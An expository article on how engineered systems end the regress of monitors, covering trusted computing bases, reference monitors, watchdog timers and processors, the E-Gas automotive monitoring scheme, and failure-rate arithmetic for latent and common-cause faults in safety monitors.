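# Trusted computing bases and watchdogs: how engineered systems end the chain of monitors

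## The regress of checkers and the terms for its last layer

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the system's security policy. A watchdog is a timer or small processor that forces a reset or a safe state unless the main system keeps sending it the right signal. The two ideas come from different fields, computer security and fault-tolerance engineering, but both address the same problem. If every component needs a monitor, then the monitor, being a component, needs one too, and the chain never ends. Real systems end the chain with a last layer, a component whose failure no other part of the running system is meant to detect.

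In a gas boiler, a controller reads the water temperature and opens or closes the gas valve to hold the water at 70 °C. A software error could leave the valve open, so the designer adds a monitor, a second small processor with its own thermometer that cuts off the gas above 95 °C. The monitor can break too. Its thermometer may stick at 60 °C, or the contacts of its relay may weld together, and nobody would notice in normal operation because the relay doesn't need to open. So the designer adds a monitor for the monitor, a circuit that feeds it a false reading of 100 °C every night and checks that the relay opens. The test circuit can break as well, and adding another circuit to test it would only move the problem up one level.

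Extra layers can still make a system much safer if they fail independently. Suppose the designer fits three cut-offs, each of which misses one overheating in a hundred. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same overheating once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if they also run the same firmware, and an error in it disables all of them on one overheating in a thousand, the boiler will go unprotected at least that often, however many cut-offs there are. Each new layer can also fail in new ways, such as shutting off the heat in January when nothing is wrong.

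Counting components is a poor way to judge how separate they are. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), an analysis of who can trigger protected actions in high-risk automated systems, reached that conclusion for a range of modelled architectures. A shared administrator, firmware key or debug interface that the model omits can put supposedly separate components under one party's control. The paper did not survey deployed systems, but one such shared element is enough for its conclusion to hold in a given case.

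Layers also tend to cover the failures that people have already thought of. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Ross Anderson, 2020) describes several British hospitals that had standby generators but no standby network. When the WannaCry malware infected machines there in May 2017, the hospitals shut down their networks to contain it. They then had to close their emergency departments, because X-ray images by then reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town.

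### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the system's safety or security. The system relies on it, but it may not deserve that reliance. Ross Anderson takes this usage from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret key material to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet, without authorisation, is "trusted but not trustworthy".

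Writers differ slightly on what "trustworthy" adds. For Ross Anderson, a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the notes for CS 161, a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, it is one that we would be justified in trusting. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, requires a trustworthy system to do what users expect and nothing else, and requires a compelling basis for believing that it does. The definitions that require evidence are the useful ones here, because a designer has no reason to end the chain at a layer nobody knows anything about, even if that layer happens never to fail. In what follows, a trustworthy component is one for which there is good evidence that it will not fail in the way that matters.

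The boiler's test circuit becomes trusted when the designer stops adding monitors, even if the circuit itself doesn't change, but making it trustworthy takes work.

### The trusted computing base

A system's TCB is the complete list of its parts that are trusted for security. Nibaldi (1979) defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a specification from the research organisation MITRE, two years before the Rushby paper to which many accounts trace the term.

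*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) explains why a popular idea of the time had run into trouble. Designers had hoped to put everything critical to security into one small program, the security kernel, and prove it correct, so that all other software would be irrelevant to security. Rushby's counterexample is the program that queues files for a printer on a military computer. It runs at the highest classification so that it can read everybody's files, while each queued file keeps its owner's classification so that the owner can check the job's progress. After printing, the program has to delete the file. The kernel forbids this because, under the military rules, a program may not modify anything classified lower than itself, since it could leak secrets that way. The practical solution is to exempt the print program from the rule and make it a "trusted process".

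Once such exemptions exist, security no longer depends on the kernel alone. An abused exemption leaks secrets just as a faulty kernel does, so somebody has to verify the kernel and the trusted processes together. This combination is what Rushby meant by the trusted computing base. He added that the formal models of the day gave no basis for verifying it: "we do not know what it is that we have to prove!" The separation kernel he proposed has a much narrower job.

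The US Defense Department adopted a wider definition in its standard for evaluating secure computers, published in 1983 and revised in 1985. The standard is known as the Orange Book, one of *The Rainbow Books*. It defines the TCB as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, "including hardware, firmware, and software", that together enforce a security policy. Unlike Rushby's version, this definition counts the processor as well as the programs. It also applies to systems without a security kernel, where the TCB may be the entire machine. The revision added a sentence, noted in the Department of Defense's *DoD Standard 5200.28* summary of changes, that allows the TCB to consist of several components as long as they enforce one unified policy.

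Designers must build the TCB so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted to maintain protection. The Orange Book acknowledges one exception, which is that enforcement also depends on administrators entering correct data, such as a user's clearance. If an administrator enters too high a clearance, even a perfect TCB will give that user access they should not have.

Because the definition refers to a policy, the TCB's boundary changes with the policy. Suppose a sports club runs a small web server on one rented machine. The web software runs under an account with no special rights, and members log in to see their own medical forms. One possible policy is that no account on the machine can access another account's files. For this kind of file protection, the University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 12 Security* includes in the TCB the operating-system kernel (the privileged core that controls memory,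 processor time and access), the file system, the configuration data, the password file, and the programs that run with administrator rights. The web software is outside the TCB, and an attacker who takes it over gets only that one account's files.

The members care about a different policy, that no member can read another member's form. All the forms are in files owned by the web software's account, so the kernel cannot distinguish between members. Only the web software can, so it is part of the trusted computing base for this policy.

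| Part of the web server | Policy: accounts cannot touch each other's files | Policy: members cannot read each other's forms |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, firmware, kernel | inside | inside |
| File system, password file, programs with administrator's rights | inside | inside |
| Web software, including the login page | outside | inside |
| A member's own browser | outside | inside, for that member's form |
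| A visitor counter under a separate ordinary account | outside | outside |

Current designs set the boundary of the TCB in the same way. The *TrustMee* system (2026) checks attestations, which are signed reports of which software a machine has loaded. It uses small plug-in programs to interpret the reports from different kinds of hardware. The host limits each plug-in's use of computing, files and the network, which keeps the plug-in outside the TCB for the host's own security. The plug-in is still inside the TCB for the correctness of the result, but only for the platform whose reports it interprets.

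### What a reference monitor must satisfy

A designer who has listed the trusted parts still needs to know what to check them for. The classic answer is older than the term TCB. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how users with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might write hostile programs. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The report set three requirements for any implementation.

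It must be tamper-proof. This rules out a monitor whose code or permission lists lie where the monitored programs can alter them.

The last checker must always be invoked, which rules out bypasses and exemptions, even well-meant ones. Anderson reasoned that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. Rushby's print program is an example.

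The monitor must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". This rules out using a large operating system as its own monitor, or relying on attack exercises to show that a system is secure. The report noted that every known team of hired attackers had so far succeeded, and that even if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the period that ran the GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always happen. GCOS itself could not serve as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The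 system was not safe from tampering either, since attackers had already broken in during several exercises.

Nibaldi restated the requirements as completeness, self-protection and verifiability. In fault-tolerance research, *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) lists three close counterparts for trusted components in protocols that let a group of computers agree even when some of them behave maliciously. They are interposition (no route around the trusted component to the resources that keep it secure), shielding (isolation from outside faults and attacks, even those that arrive through the component's own interface) and validation. The list does not include size, and validation can use any process that gives the needed assurance.

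The Defense Department also loosened the wording. The 1983 text required an explanation of why the monitor is "tamperproof", which the 1985 text changed to "tamper resistant", as the Department of Defense summary shows. In the Orange Book, "small enough" means simple enough in organisation and complexity. Systems that are too complex because their makers added security to an existing design can still receive ratings, but only low ones, on the ground that they cannot be tested exhaustively.

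### Faults and fail-safe design

Anderson's requirements address hostile programs, and his report assumed hardware that works or tolerates its own faults. Fault-tolerance engineers assume instead that hardware can fail, and they need a few more terms.

A fault is a defect in a component, such as a welded relay or a wrong line of code, that can make it fail. A latent fault has no visible effect until a second fault occurs. The boiler's welded relay is a latent fault because it does no harm until the controller leaves the gas on. Monitors are especially prone to latent faults because they rarely have to act. In a common-cause failure, one event or mistake disables several components that the designer assumed would fail separately, as the shared firmware does to the three cut-offs.

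A fail-safe component is one whose own failure puts the system in a safe state. A design can be fail-safe against one failure and not another. A gas valve with a spring that closes it unless current holds it open is fail-safe against a power cut, but a speck of grit may still hold it open. People can also disagree about which state is the safe one. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) uses the example of electric locks. An office door that unlocks in a power cut is fail-safe, since the staff can get out. In the same building, the door of a safe full of secret documents should be "fail-secure", meaning that it stays locked.

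### Ways to end the regress

A last layer is unmonitored in the sense that nothing watches it while it runs. Engineers may still have examined it, often more thoroughly than anything else in the system. The Orange Book distinguishes "life-cycle assurance", which covers controlled design, testing, and re-evaluation after changes, from "operational assurance", which covers the features that enforce the policy while the system runs. Without a run-time monitor, engineers need other reasons to trust the last layer. They have five ways to provide them, and often use several in the same machine.

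- Verify the last layer before use. In the method that Nibaldi describes, the verifier shows that a precise specification satisfies a mathematical model of the policy, then that the program matches the specification, and then that the machine code matches the program.

- Test it at intervals. A technician visits the boiler once a year, heats the monitor's thermometer and sees whether the gas goes off. From the lowest class that carries any requirements upwards, the Orange Book demands features for periodically checking that the TCB's hardware and firmware still work correctly.

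- Let two components check each other. The boiler's monitor watches the controller, and the controller in turn sends the monitor a question every second and shuts the valve if the answer is wrong or late. The chain bends round into a loop.

- Make its failure safe. If the monitor must keep supplying current to hold the gas valve open, a dead monitor means a cold house. Many watchdogs work on this principle.

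- Stop where the remaining risk is acceptable. In safety engineering, as Ross Anderson explains, a safety policy states how risks will stay below an acceptable threshold. Somebody estimates how often the controller and the last layer will fail together, compares the figure with the threshold, and adds no further monitor if it is low enough.

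## Watchdog timers and what checks them

The simplest watchdog is a counter with its own clock and a wire to the processor's reset input. Fitted to the boiler controller described earlier, it might work like this:

1. When the power comes on, the counter starts at 100 and drops by one every millisecond.
2. The controller's program runs in a loop. It reads the thermometer, decides whether the water needs heat, sets the gas valve and then writes to the watchdog, which puts the counter back to 100. Engineers call this write a refresh, or "kicking the dog". One pass takes 20 milliseconds (ms), so the counter rarely falls below 80.
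3. One day the program hangs, waiting for a reply from a thermometer that has come loose. The refreshes stop, and 100 ms after the last one the counter reaches zero.
4. The watchdog pulls the reset line. The processor starts again from its first instruction, and the valve loses its current and closes until the program is running.

The timeout has to be short enough that the system stays safe even if no program is working during that time. Boiler water hardly warms in 100 ms, but a motor that can reach a dangerous speed in 50 ms would need a shorter timeout.

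The separate clock matters because a bad solder joint on the processor's timing crystal would otherwise stop both the processor and the watchdog. Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, notes that most watchdogs built into processor chips share the processor's clock, and he advises against them wherever a failure would matter. He also insists that the watchdog fully reset the processor. Some designers prefer it to trigger an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its work and run a short routine. The routine can record what went wrong, but it needs a working processor. Ganssle once traced an instrument's failures to a motor in another room, which induced a pulse of less than a nanosecond on one of the processor's inputs and left the chip in an undocumented state that only a reset could clear.

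A plain watchdog timer catches a program that has stopped or is stuck in a loop that doesn't refresh the timer. It can miss a program that has jumped to the wrong place in memory, since the code running there may refresh the watchdog by accident or even switch it off. Several chips therefore require the program to write 0x55 and then 0xAA to refresh the watchdog. However, memory tests often write the same pair, so a test that writes outside its intended memory area could keep the watchdog from triggering.

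Runaway code can also undo what the watchdog has done. Ganssle was present when this happened with a gauge that measured hot steel by sending gamma rays through it. Faulty hardware crashed the program, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. The crashed code was still running, however, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while the company's vice-president for engineering had his head in the path of the beam. He would not have been exposed if the shutter had stayed closed until somebody reopened it by hand.

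### Clementine

The American spacecraft Clementine, which mapped the Moon for two months in 1994, had a watchdog that nobody used. According to NASA, controllers sent the spacecraft towards the asteroid Geographos on 3 May. On 7 May its computer hit a floating-point exception, a kind of arithmetic error that the software had handled about 3,000 times before. This time the computer hung, and at least one thruster stayed on.

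The designers had written a timeout to shut off a stuck thruster, but it was part of the software that hung, so it never ran. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset brought the computer back. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* gives the length of the misfire as 11 minutes, which suggests that the gas ran out while they were still trying. The misfire left the spacecraft spinning 80 times a minute. It stayed in orbit around the Earth, but the asteroid flyby was cancelled, along with the autonomous navigation test that, according to the National Academies, was planned to accompany it.

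Ganssle reports that the processor's built-in watchdog had gone unused over the lead software designer's objections. Ground controllers had already revived the computer by hardware reset about 16 times, so they were doing a watchdog's job, but slowly. The software team later wished they had used the built-in watchdog, though they doubted that a simple one would have caught this failure. They may have been right, because a hung program can still be running a loop that happens to refresh the watchdog.

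### Windows and questions

A windowed watchdog catches that loop because it resets the processor if a refresh comes too early as well as too late. One family of Freescale chips has a mode that accepts refreshes only in the last quarter of the period. With a 100 ms period, the boiler program would have to refresh between 75 and 100 ms after the previous refresh, and runaway code that refreshed every tenth of a millisecond would trigger a reset at once. If the watchdog has its own clock, it can also detect when the processor's clock has drifted far enough to push a refresh outside the window.

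Neither timer can detect a program that is wrong but on time. If the boiler's program misreads 90 °C as 60 °C, it will keep heating the water and still refresh the watchdog on time. Ganssle describes a kitchen extractor hood whose fan and lights went on and off at random until its owner cut the power at the breaker panel. He doubts that a conventional watchdog would have helped, because corrupt data trips a watchdog only when it badly disturbs the order or timing of execution.

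A question-and-answer watchdog checks more than whether the processor's signal arrives on time. It sends the processor a question, and the processor must compute the correct reply by running specified parts of its program. *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, a Bosch patent (Bederina and Zeller, 1999), describes an early version for car engines. The watchdog selects a question at random and sends it as a pulse of a certain length. The question determines which subprograms the processor must run. The processor adds one to a first counter when it enters each subprogram and two to a second counter when it leaves. It then sends both totals back as pulse lengths, and the watchdog compares them with the expected totals.

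If a question selects three subprograms, the right answer is 3 and 6. If the processor skips one of them, it gives 2 and 4, and if it enters all three but never properly leaves the last, it gives 3 and 4. The question is chosen at random to catch a processor that keeps repeating an old answer. Bederina and Zeller found two different questions sufficient. A processor stuck on one answer would then be right half the time, but would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten questions in a row.

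Questions can also test the processor itself. *Monitoring computer in a control device* (Jacobi and Bohm, 2015), a patent from the car-parts maker Continental, describes one series of questions that checks memory and the order in which the program runs, and another that exercises the processor's instruction set. A processor that has begun to add incorrectly will give a wrong answer. Replies must also arrive within a time window, so the scheme includes the timing check of a windowed watchdog.

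These checks establish that the processor is executing the program as written. They would not detect a programming error, such as typing 170 °C where the boiler needed 70 °C, because the processor would still answer every one of the watchdog's questions correctly.

### What a refresh should depend on

Most controllers run several tasks in turn, and one task can fail while the others keep running. The boiler might have separate tasks for the thermometer, the valve, the display and the radio link to the room thermostat. A watchdog refresh from the display task doesn't show that the valve task is still running.

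Refreshing a watchdog from a timer interrupt defeats its purpose, even though the interrupt's regularity makes it convenient. The timer hardware triggers the interrupt routine whether or not any task is running, so the refreshes would arrive on time even if every task were blocked. Refreshing from the least urgent task is a subtler mistake. When a more urgent task stops running, the least urgent task gets more processor time and keeps refreshing the watchdog, even though its running seems to show that every more urgent task has had its turn.

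In the design Ganssle recommends, every task adds one to its own count each time it runs. A separate watchdog task, the only part of the software with access to the watchdog hardware, checks all the counts at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. At that interval, a task that should run every 50 ms should have a count of about 20. If every count is between its minimum and maximum, the watchdog task resets them all to zero and refreshes the timer. If any count is out of range, it halts and lets the timer run out. Because the counts restart from zero after each refresh, if runaway code jumps into the watchdog task, the counts will probably still be too low for the task to refresh the timer.

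Choosing the limits takes the most work. Some tasks respond to irregular events, such as messages from other computers, and nobody can calculate how often they will run. Ganssle's method is to run the product's full set of tests, for a week if necessary, in a mode that records the highest and lowest counts, and then to add a margin by hand. Tasks that run once an hour need a separate, slower check, or they go unmonitored.

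The watchdog task doesn't need another task to check whether it is still running. If it stops, it no longer refreshes the timer, and the timer resets the processor. This reset doesn't protect against a badly chosen limit. If somebody sets the minimum for the valve task to zero, that task can stop running without any other part of the system detecting it.

### The Toyota dispute

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma in October 2013, a jury heard testimony about how a car's watchdog should be refreshed. The plaintiffs said a 2005 Toyota Camry had accelerated out of its driver's control before crashing in 2007. The crash badly injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the engine computer's watchdog could not detect the death of the major tasks. Philip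 Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, another expert for the plaintiffs, criticised the use of a timer interrupt to refresh the watchdog. Barr said that one corrupted bit in memory could kill the task that calculated the throttle angle, and that the throttle might then stay open while the refreshes continued. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

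Two years earlier, NASA engineers had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion after the US road-safety regulator asked them to search Toyota's electronics for a cause of unintended acceleration. Their February 2011 report identified no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents. The regulator attributed the known cases to sticking accelerator pedals and to floor mats that trapped the pedal. NASA's engineers added that their failure to find proof did not mean the electronics could never cause such an event.

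The two findings are compatible because NASA was looking for a fault that opens the throttle, while much of the experts' criticism concerned what the watchdog would do if such a fault occurred. The watchdog could therefore be bad even if NASA's search found no such fault. But its flaws don't show that a task died in Bookout's car, and restarting a computer normally erases the evidence of a task's death. The criticism of the refresh is the better-supported part of the case because it depends on how the design works, not on a theory of the crash.

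### Watchdog processors

*Concurrent Error Detection Using Watchdog Processors* (Mahmood and McCluskey, 1988) surveys a more thorough monitor, the watchdog processor. This small second processor follows what the main one does and compares it with information prepared beforehand. It needs less hardware than fully duplicating the main processor.

The main technique checks the program's flow. Before the system goes into service, a software tool divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish without branching. The tool computes a short number, called a signature, from the instructions in each block and stores it. While the program runs, the watchdog processor recomputes the signature from the instructions that the main processor fetches and compares it with the stored one at the end of each block.

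In a simplified scheme, the signature is the last two digits of the sum of a block's instruction codes. A block with the codes 17, 42 and 65 adds up to 124, so its signature is 24. If a memory fault turns 42 into 46, the watchdog processor gets 28 and raises an error. Swapping two instructions doesn't change the sum, so practical schemes use codes that also depend on order.

In a simpler variant, the compiler gives each block an arbitrary number, and the program reports the number as it enters the block. The watchdog processor then checks that the program's structure allows that block to follow the previous one. Bederina and Zeller's two counters are similar but cruder.

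Signatures catch damage to the program and jumps to the wrong place, often within a few instructions, whereas a timer would need its full timeout. Like questions and answers, they miss mistakes in the program itself, because the tool computes them from that program. They also miss cases where wrong data sends the program down a branch that is permitted but wrong for the situation. The survey describes a watchdog processor that looks for such errors by testing whether results are reasonable. In the boiler, it might reject a reading that has risen by 30 °C in one second.

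### Three levels in a car engine

German carmakers combined these methods in E-Gas, an engine-control scheme named after the electronic accelerator pedal, with which software controls how far the throttle opens. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (Whiteberry, 2019), an engineer's commentary on the standard, reports that Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and VW found their monitoring systems were much alike and agreed to standardize them.

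The monitor guards against unintended acceleration, which the standard rates at level B on the car industry's scale of safety requirements, where A is the least strict and D the strictest. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* explains that missing acceleration and unwanted deceleration get no safety rating and need only normal quality management. This makes monitoring much easier, because the monitor can cut the engine's power whenever it detects a possible fault.

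Level 1, the function level, reads the pedal, calculates how much torque the driver wants, and controls the engine's throttle, fuel and ignition.

Level 2, function monitoring, checks whether the result makes sense. In Bederina and Zeller's version, it compares the pedal with the throttle. If the driver has released the pedal and the throttle is still wide open, something is wrong, unless cruise control or a similar function has requested power. Unlike a timer, this check can catch a level 1 program that is wrong but on time. The standard calls for developing the two levels separately, so that one mistake is less likely to affect both.

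Level 2, which monitors the control program in level 1, runs on the same processor. Earlier designs used a second computer for monitoring, but Bederina and Zeller dropped it to save money and parts. A hardware fault could therefore corrupt both the control program and its monitor.

Level 3, controller monitoring, covers that case. Part of it runs on the main processor, where it tests the memory and instructions that level 2 depends on. The other part is a separate monitoring module, a small chip that sends questions to the main processor and can independently switch off the output stages, the circuits that drive the throttle and other actuators. In its guidance for designers building an E-Gas system around one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments also assigns level 3 to an external device.

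Electrical interference can garble a message in a healthy car, so the module tolerates an occasional wrong answer and keeps an error count. In Jacobi and Bohm's design, a wrong answer can add two points to the count, while a right one subtracts one. At one threshold the module disables the output stages, and at a higher one it can reset the whole system. Jacobi and Bohm mention another possible reaction, a restricted emergency mode that leaves just enough function for the car to roll to a stop on the hard shoulder.

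### Closing the loop

A monitoring module that could no longer detect wrong answers would appear to work as long as the main processor gave only right ones. The main processor therefore tests the module by sending it wrong answers. Another Bosch patent, *System and method for the monitoring of a measurement and control device* (Haas, Frank and Meier, 2005), works through a numerical example.

The module adds three points for each wrong answer, subtracts one for each right answer, and resets the main processor when the count reaches 13. The count starts at 11, so a processor that is defective from the beginning triggers a reset with its first wrong answer. In normal running the count falls towards zero. From zero, five wrong answers in a row (3, 6, 9, 12, 15) trigger a reset, which takes about 200 ms at 40 ms per exchange.

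When the module's error count is low enough for the test to be safe, the main processor deliberately gives a wrong answer and records what the count should now be. In every 32nd exchange, or about every 1.3 seconds, the module sends its actual count instead of a question. If the two numbers differ, the main processor adds three to a separate counter of disagreements, and if they match, it subtracts one. A module that has stopped detecting errors will send a count that is too low, so the two numbers will differ.

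The deliberate errors can also speed up the module's reaction. If the main processor holds the count at 10, one genuine wrong answer triggers a reset, and the reaction time drops from 200 ms to about 40 ms. But a single burst of interference will then also reset the engine computer, so Haas and colleagues treat the count level as a trade-off between safety and availability.

Production cars use the same kind of mutual check. A repair manual reproduced in Operation CHARM's *Electronic Control Unit Monitoring* describes an engine computer that continuously checks the monitoring module's error counter. It also checks once per driving cycle that the module can switch off the output stages. If either check fails, the computer resets and runs no functions.

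A module that dies altogether is easier to deal with. Jacobi and Bohm give it two output wires, and the output stages stay on only while one wire is high and the other is low. They assume that a dead chip will leave both wires high or both low, which turns the output stages off.

These checks let the processor and the module monitor each other, so neither has to be the last monitor in the chain. Two components are enough because the system doesn't need to determine which one is faulty. If they disagree, the engine loses power, which the standard counts as safe. The same approach would be dangerous in an aircraft's flight controls, where switching off is not safe. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a practitioner's guide, recommends E-Gas for systems rated B or lower. It suggests that designers of self-driving cars, which must keep working after a fault, look to aviation for other architectures.

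The loop cannot detect some faults. If the level 2 software contains the wrong limit for permissible torque, the processor will apply that limit and still answer every question correctly. A faulty power supply could disturb the processor and the module at once, so the E-Gas guidelines call for monitoring the supply and for shut-off paths that still work when its voltage drifts. The guidelines also require the car to remain controllable when a single error occurs alongside a latent one, such as a failed switch-off circuit.

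## Hidden faults in monitors and where safety standards stop counting

A failed monitor is a latent fault because a monitor doesn't intervene until the main system fails. If the relay in the boiler's monitor welds shut in March and the controller fails in November, the boiler will have run unprotected for eight months without anyone noticing. The longer the weld stays hidden, the more likely the controller is to fail in the meantime.

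Periodic tests limit how long a dead monitor can stay in service. If a technician heats the monitor's thermometer every T hours and replaces the monitor whenever the gas stays on, the limit is T hours.

### The test interval

Suppose the controller fails dangerously at an average rate of λf per hour, and the monitor dies at a rate of λm per hour. The rate of unprotected overheating then follows in three steps:

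1. Just after a test, the monitor works. The probability that it has died t hours later is 1 − e^(−λm × t), which is very close to λm × t as long as that product is small.
2. This probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λm × T just before the next test. Its average over the interval is λm × T / 2.
3. The controller can fail at any moment in the interval, and λm × T / 2 is the average chance that the monitor is dead when it does. The dangerous rate is therefore about λf × λm × T / 2.

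Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λf = 10⁻⁵) and its monitor fails once in a million hours (λm = 10⁻⁶). Testing the monitor every 10,000 hours, or about every fourteen months, leaves it out of action 0.5% of the time, and the rate of unprotected dangerous failures is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing every 10 hours cuts that rate to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Across a million boilers running continuously, one would overheat unprotected every 20 hours with the longer test interval and every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years, with the shorter one.

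The approximation, half the failure rate times the test interval, closely matches fuller calculations. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a sensor that fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and is tested every four years. With eight hours allowed for repairs, the chance of finding the sensor dead is about 8.76 × 10⁻⁴. The approximation gives the same number to three significant figures.

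Real tests miss some faults, though. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) counts those faults separately because they stay hidden for much longer. Suppose an automatic test every 10 hours finds 90% of the monitor's faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until a technician's more thorough test every 10,000 hours. The dangerous rate is then λf × λm × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5,000), or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is a hundred times the rate with a perfect 10-hour test, and nearly all of it comes from the faults the automatic test misses.

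Repairs take time too. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the hardware part of the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, counts the wait for a repair as time when the car is exposed to a second fault. Its examples assume that a driver makes 20 more trips with an amber warning light on but only one with a red light, and that an average trip lasts an hour. If the boiler's owner also took 20 hours to replace a dead monitor, the rate with a perfect 10-hour test would rise from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Testing more often would then lower the rate only a little unless repairs also became faster.

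### Checkers that reveal their own faults

Some checking circuits, called self-checking checkers, need no separate test because their normal operation exposes their faults. If a checker had a single output wire on which 0 meant "no error", a wire stuck at 0 would go undetected. A two-rail checker therefore uses pairs of wires that carry opposite values when there is no fault. The pairs might come from two copies of a circuit, one with inverted outputs. If the copies disagree, both wires in a pair carry the same value.

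The smallest two-rail checker takes two pairs, (a0, a1) and (b0, b1), and combines them into one output pair:

z0 = a0b0 + a1b1

z1 = a0b1 + a1b0

Here two letters side by side mean AND, and the plus sign means OR. For the valid input a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), z0 is 0 + 0 = 0 and z1 is 1 + 0 = 1. The outputs differ, so the checker signals no error. If a fault turns a into (1, 1) and b stays (0, 1), z0 is 0 + 1 = 1 and z1 is 1 + 0 = 1. The outputs are equal, which signals an error. Because the output is also a pair, checkers can feed other checkers, and seven of them reduce eight pairs to one.

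Suppose the checker itself breaks and its output z0 sticks at 1. The valid input a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) then produces (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), and the equal outputs reveal the fault. The valid input a = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) doesn't expose it, because z0 should be 1 anyway. If any single wire in the circuit sticks at 0 or 1, at least one of the four valid input combinations makes the outputs equal.

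This self-checking property holds only if faults arrive one at a time and all four valid input combinations appear after each fault and before the next. If the inputs stay at a = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) for weeks, z0 can stick at 1 undetected. If a0 then drops to 0, a healthy checker would output (0, 0) and signal an error, but the broken one outputs (1, 0), which looks valid.

In a busy processor, all four combinations may appear within microseconds, which makes T in the formula tiny. In a boiler circuit that changes state only when the heating comes on, T could be as long as a whole summer.

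Another component still has to read the last pair of wires. If that component stays on only while one wire is high and the other is low, like the output stages in Jacobi and Bohm's engine design, it will switch off when both of the checker's outputs go dead.

### Failures with a shared cause

The formula multiplies two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. ISO 26262 defines failures as independent when the probability of both occurring equals the product of their separate probabilities, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*.

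Suppose 1% of the monitor's failures share a cause with a controller failure. For example, a voltage surge might weld the monitor's relay and also leave the controller holding the gas valve open. These shared failures occur at 1% × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. More frequent tests don't reduce this rate, because both parts fail together and there is no hidden fault to find beforehand.

The designer could add a second monitor of the same type, tested at the same time and vulnerable to the same surge. The dangerous rates per hour would then be as follows:

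| Design | Test every 10,000 hours | Test every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all failures independent | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One monitor, 1% of its failures shared | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two monitors, same shared cause | 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁸ |

The second monitor removes most of the danger when tests are rare, because the two monitors are unlikely to be broken at the same time. When tests are frequent, it removes only about half a percent of the danger. Adding more monitors with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 10⁻⁸.

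Another layer stops being worthwhile at roughly the test interval T where the independent part, λf × λm × T / 2, equals the shared part, 1% of λm. The monitor's own failure rate cancels out, leaving T = 0.02 / λf. For this boiler, that is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. If tests are much more frequent than that, the designer gains more from protecting the monitor against the surge, perhaps with its own power supply, than from adding a copy of it.

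The 1% figure may be too low. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cautiously assumes 10% in one calculation, even for duplicated parts that pass a points-based check of their resistance to common causes. At 10%, the boiler's floor would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and shared causes would dominate at any test interval below 20,000 hours. Analysts can also leave out shared causes entirely. They often use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that analysts tend to believe events are independent once they have drawn them separately.

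This arithmetic doesn't cover design mistakes. If a programmer mistakenly sets the monitor's limit to 170 °C, the monitor is useless from the day it is installed, and an hourly failure rate can't describe that fault.

### What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 ask of monitors

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for road vehicles. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that IEC 61508 limits the probability of failing when needed for a safety function that has to act at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. The boiler's controller fails about once in eleven years, so its monitor is in the first group, and the monitor's probability of failing when needed is the λm × T / 2 in the formula.

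Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of a part's dangerous failures that automatic checks detect while the system is in use. Proof tests happen at longer intervals and look for the faults that those checks miss. In safety calculations, an undetected fault may last until the next proof test, or for the whole life of the part if there is none.

IEC 61508 also limits the coverage that a designer may claim for each kind of check. According to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a watchdog with its own clock can earn at most "low" coverage if it is a plain timer, "medium" if it is windowed, and "high" if it checks both timing and the order of the program's steps. In ISO's guidance for cars, these words typically stand for 60%, 90% and 99%. For designs outside the list, the paper regards deliberately inserting faults as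 the only way to validate a claim.

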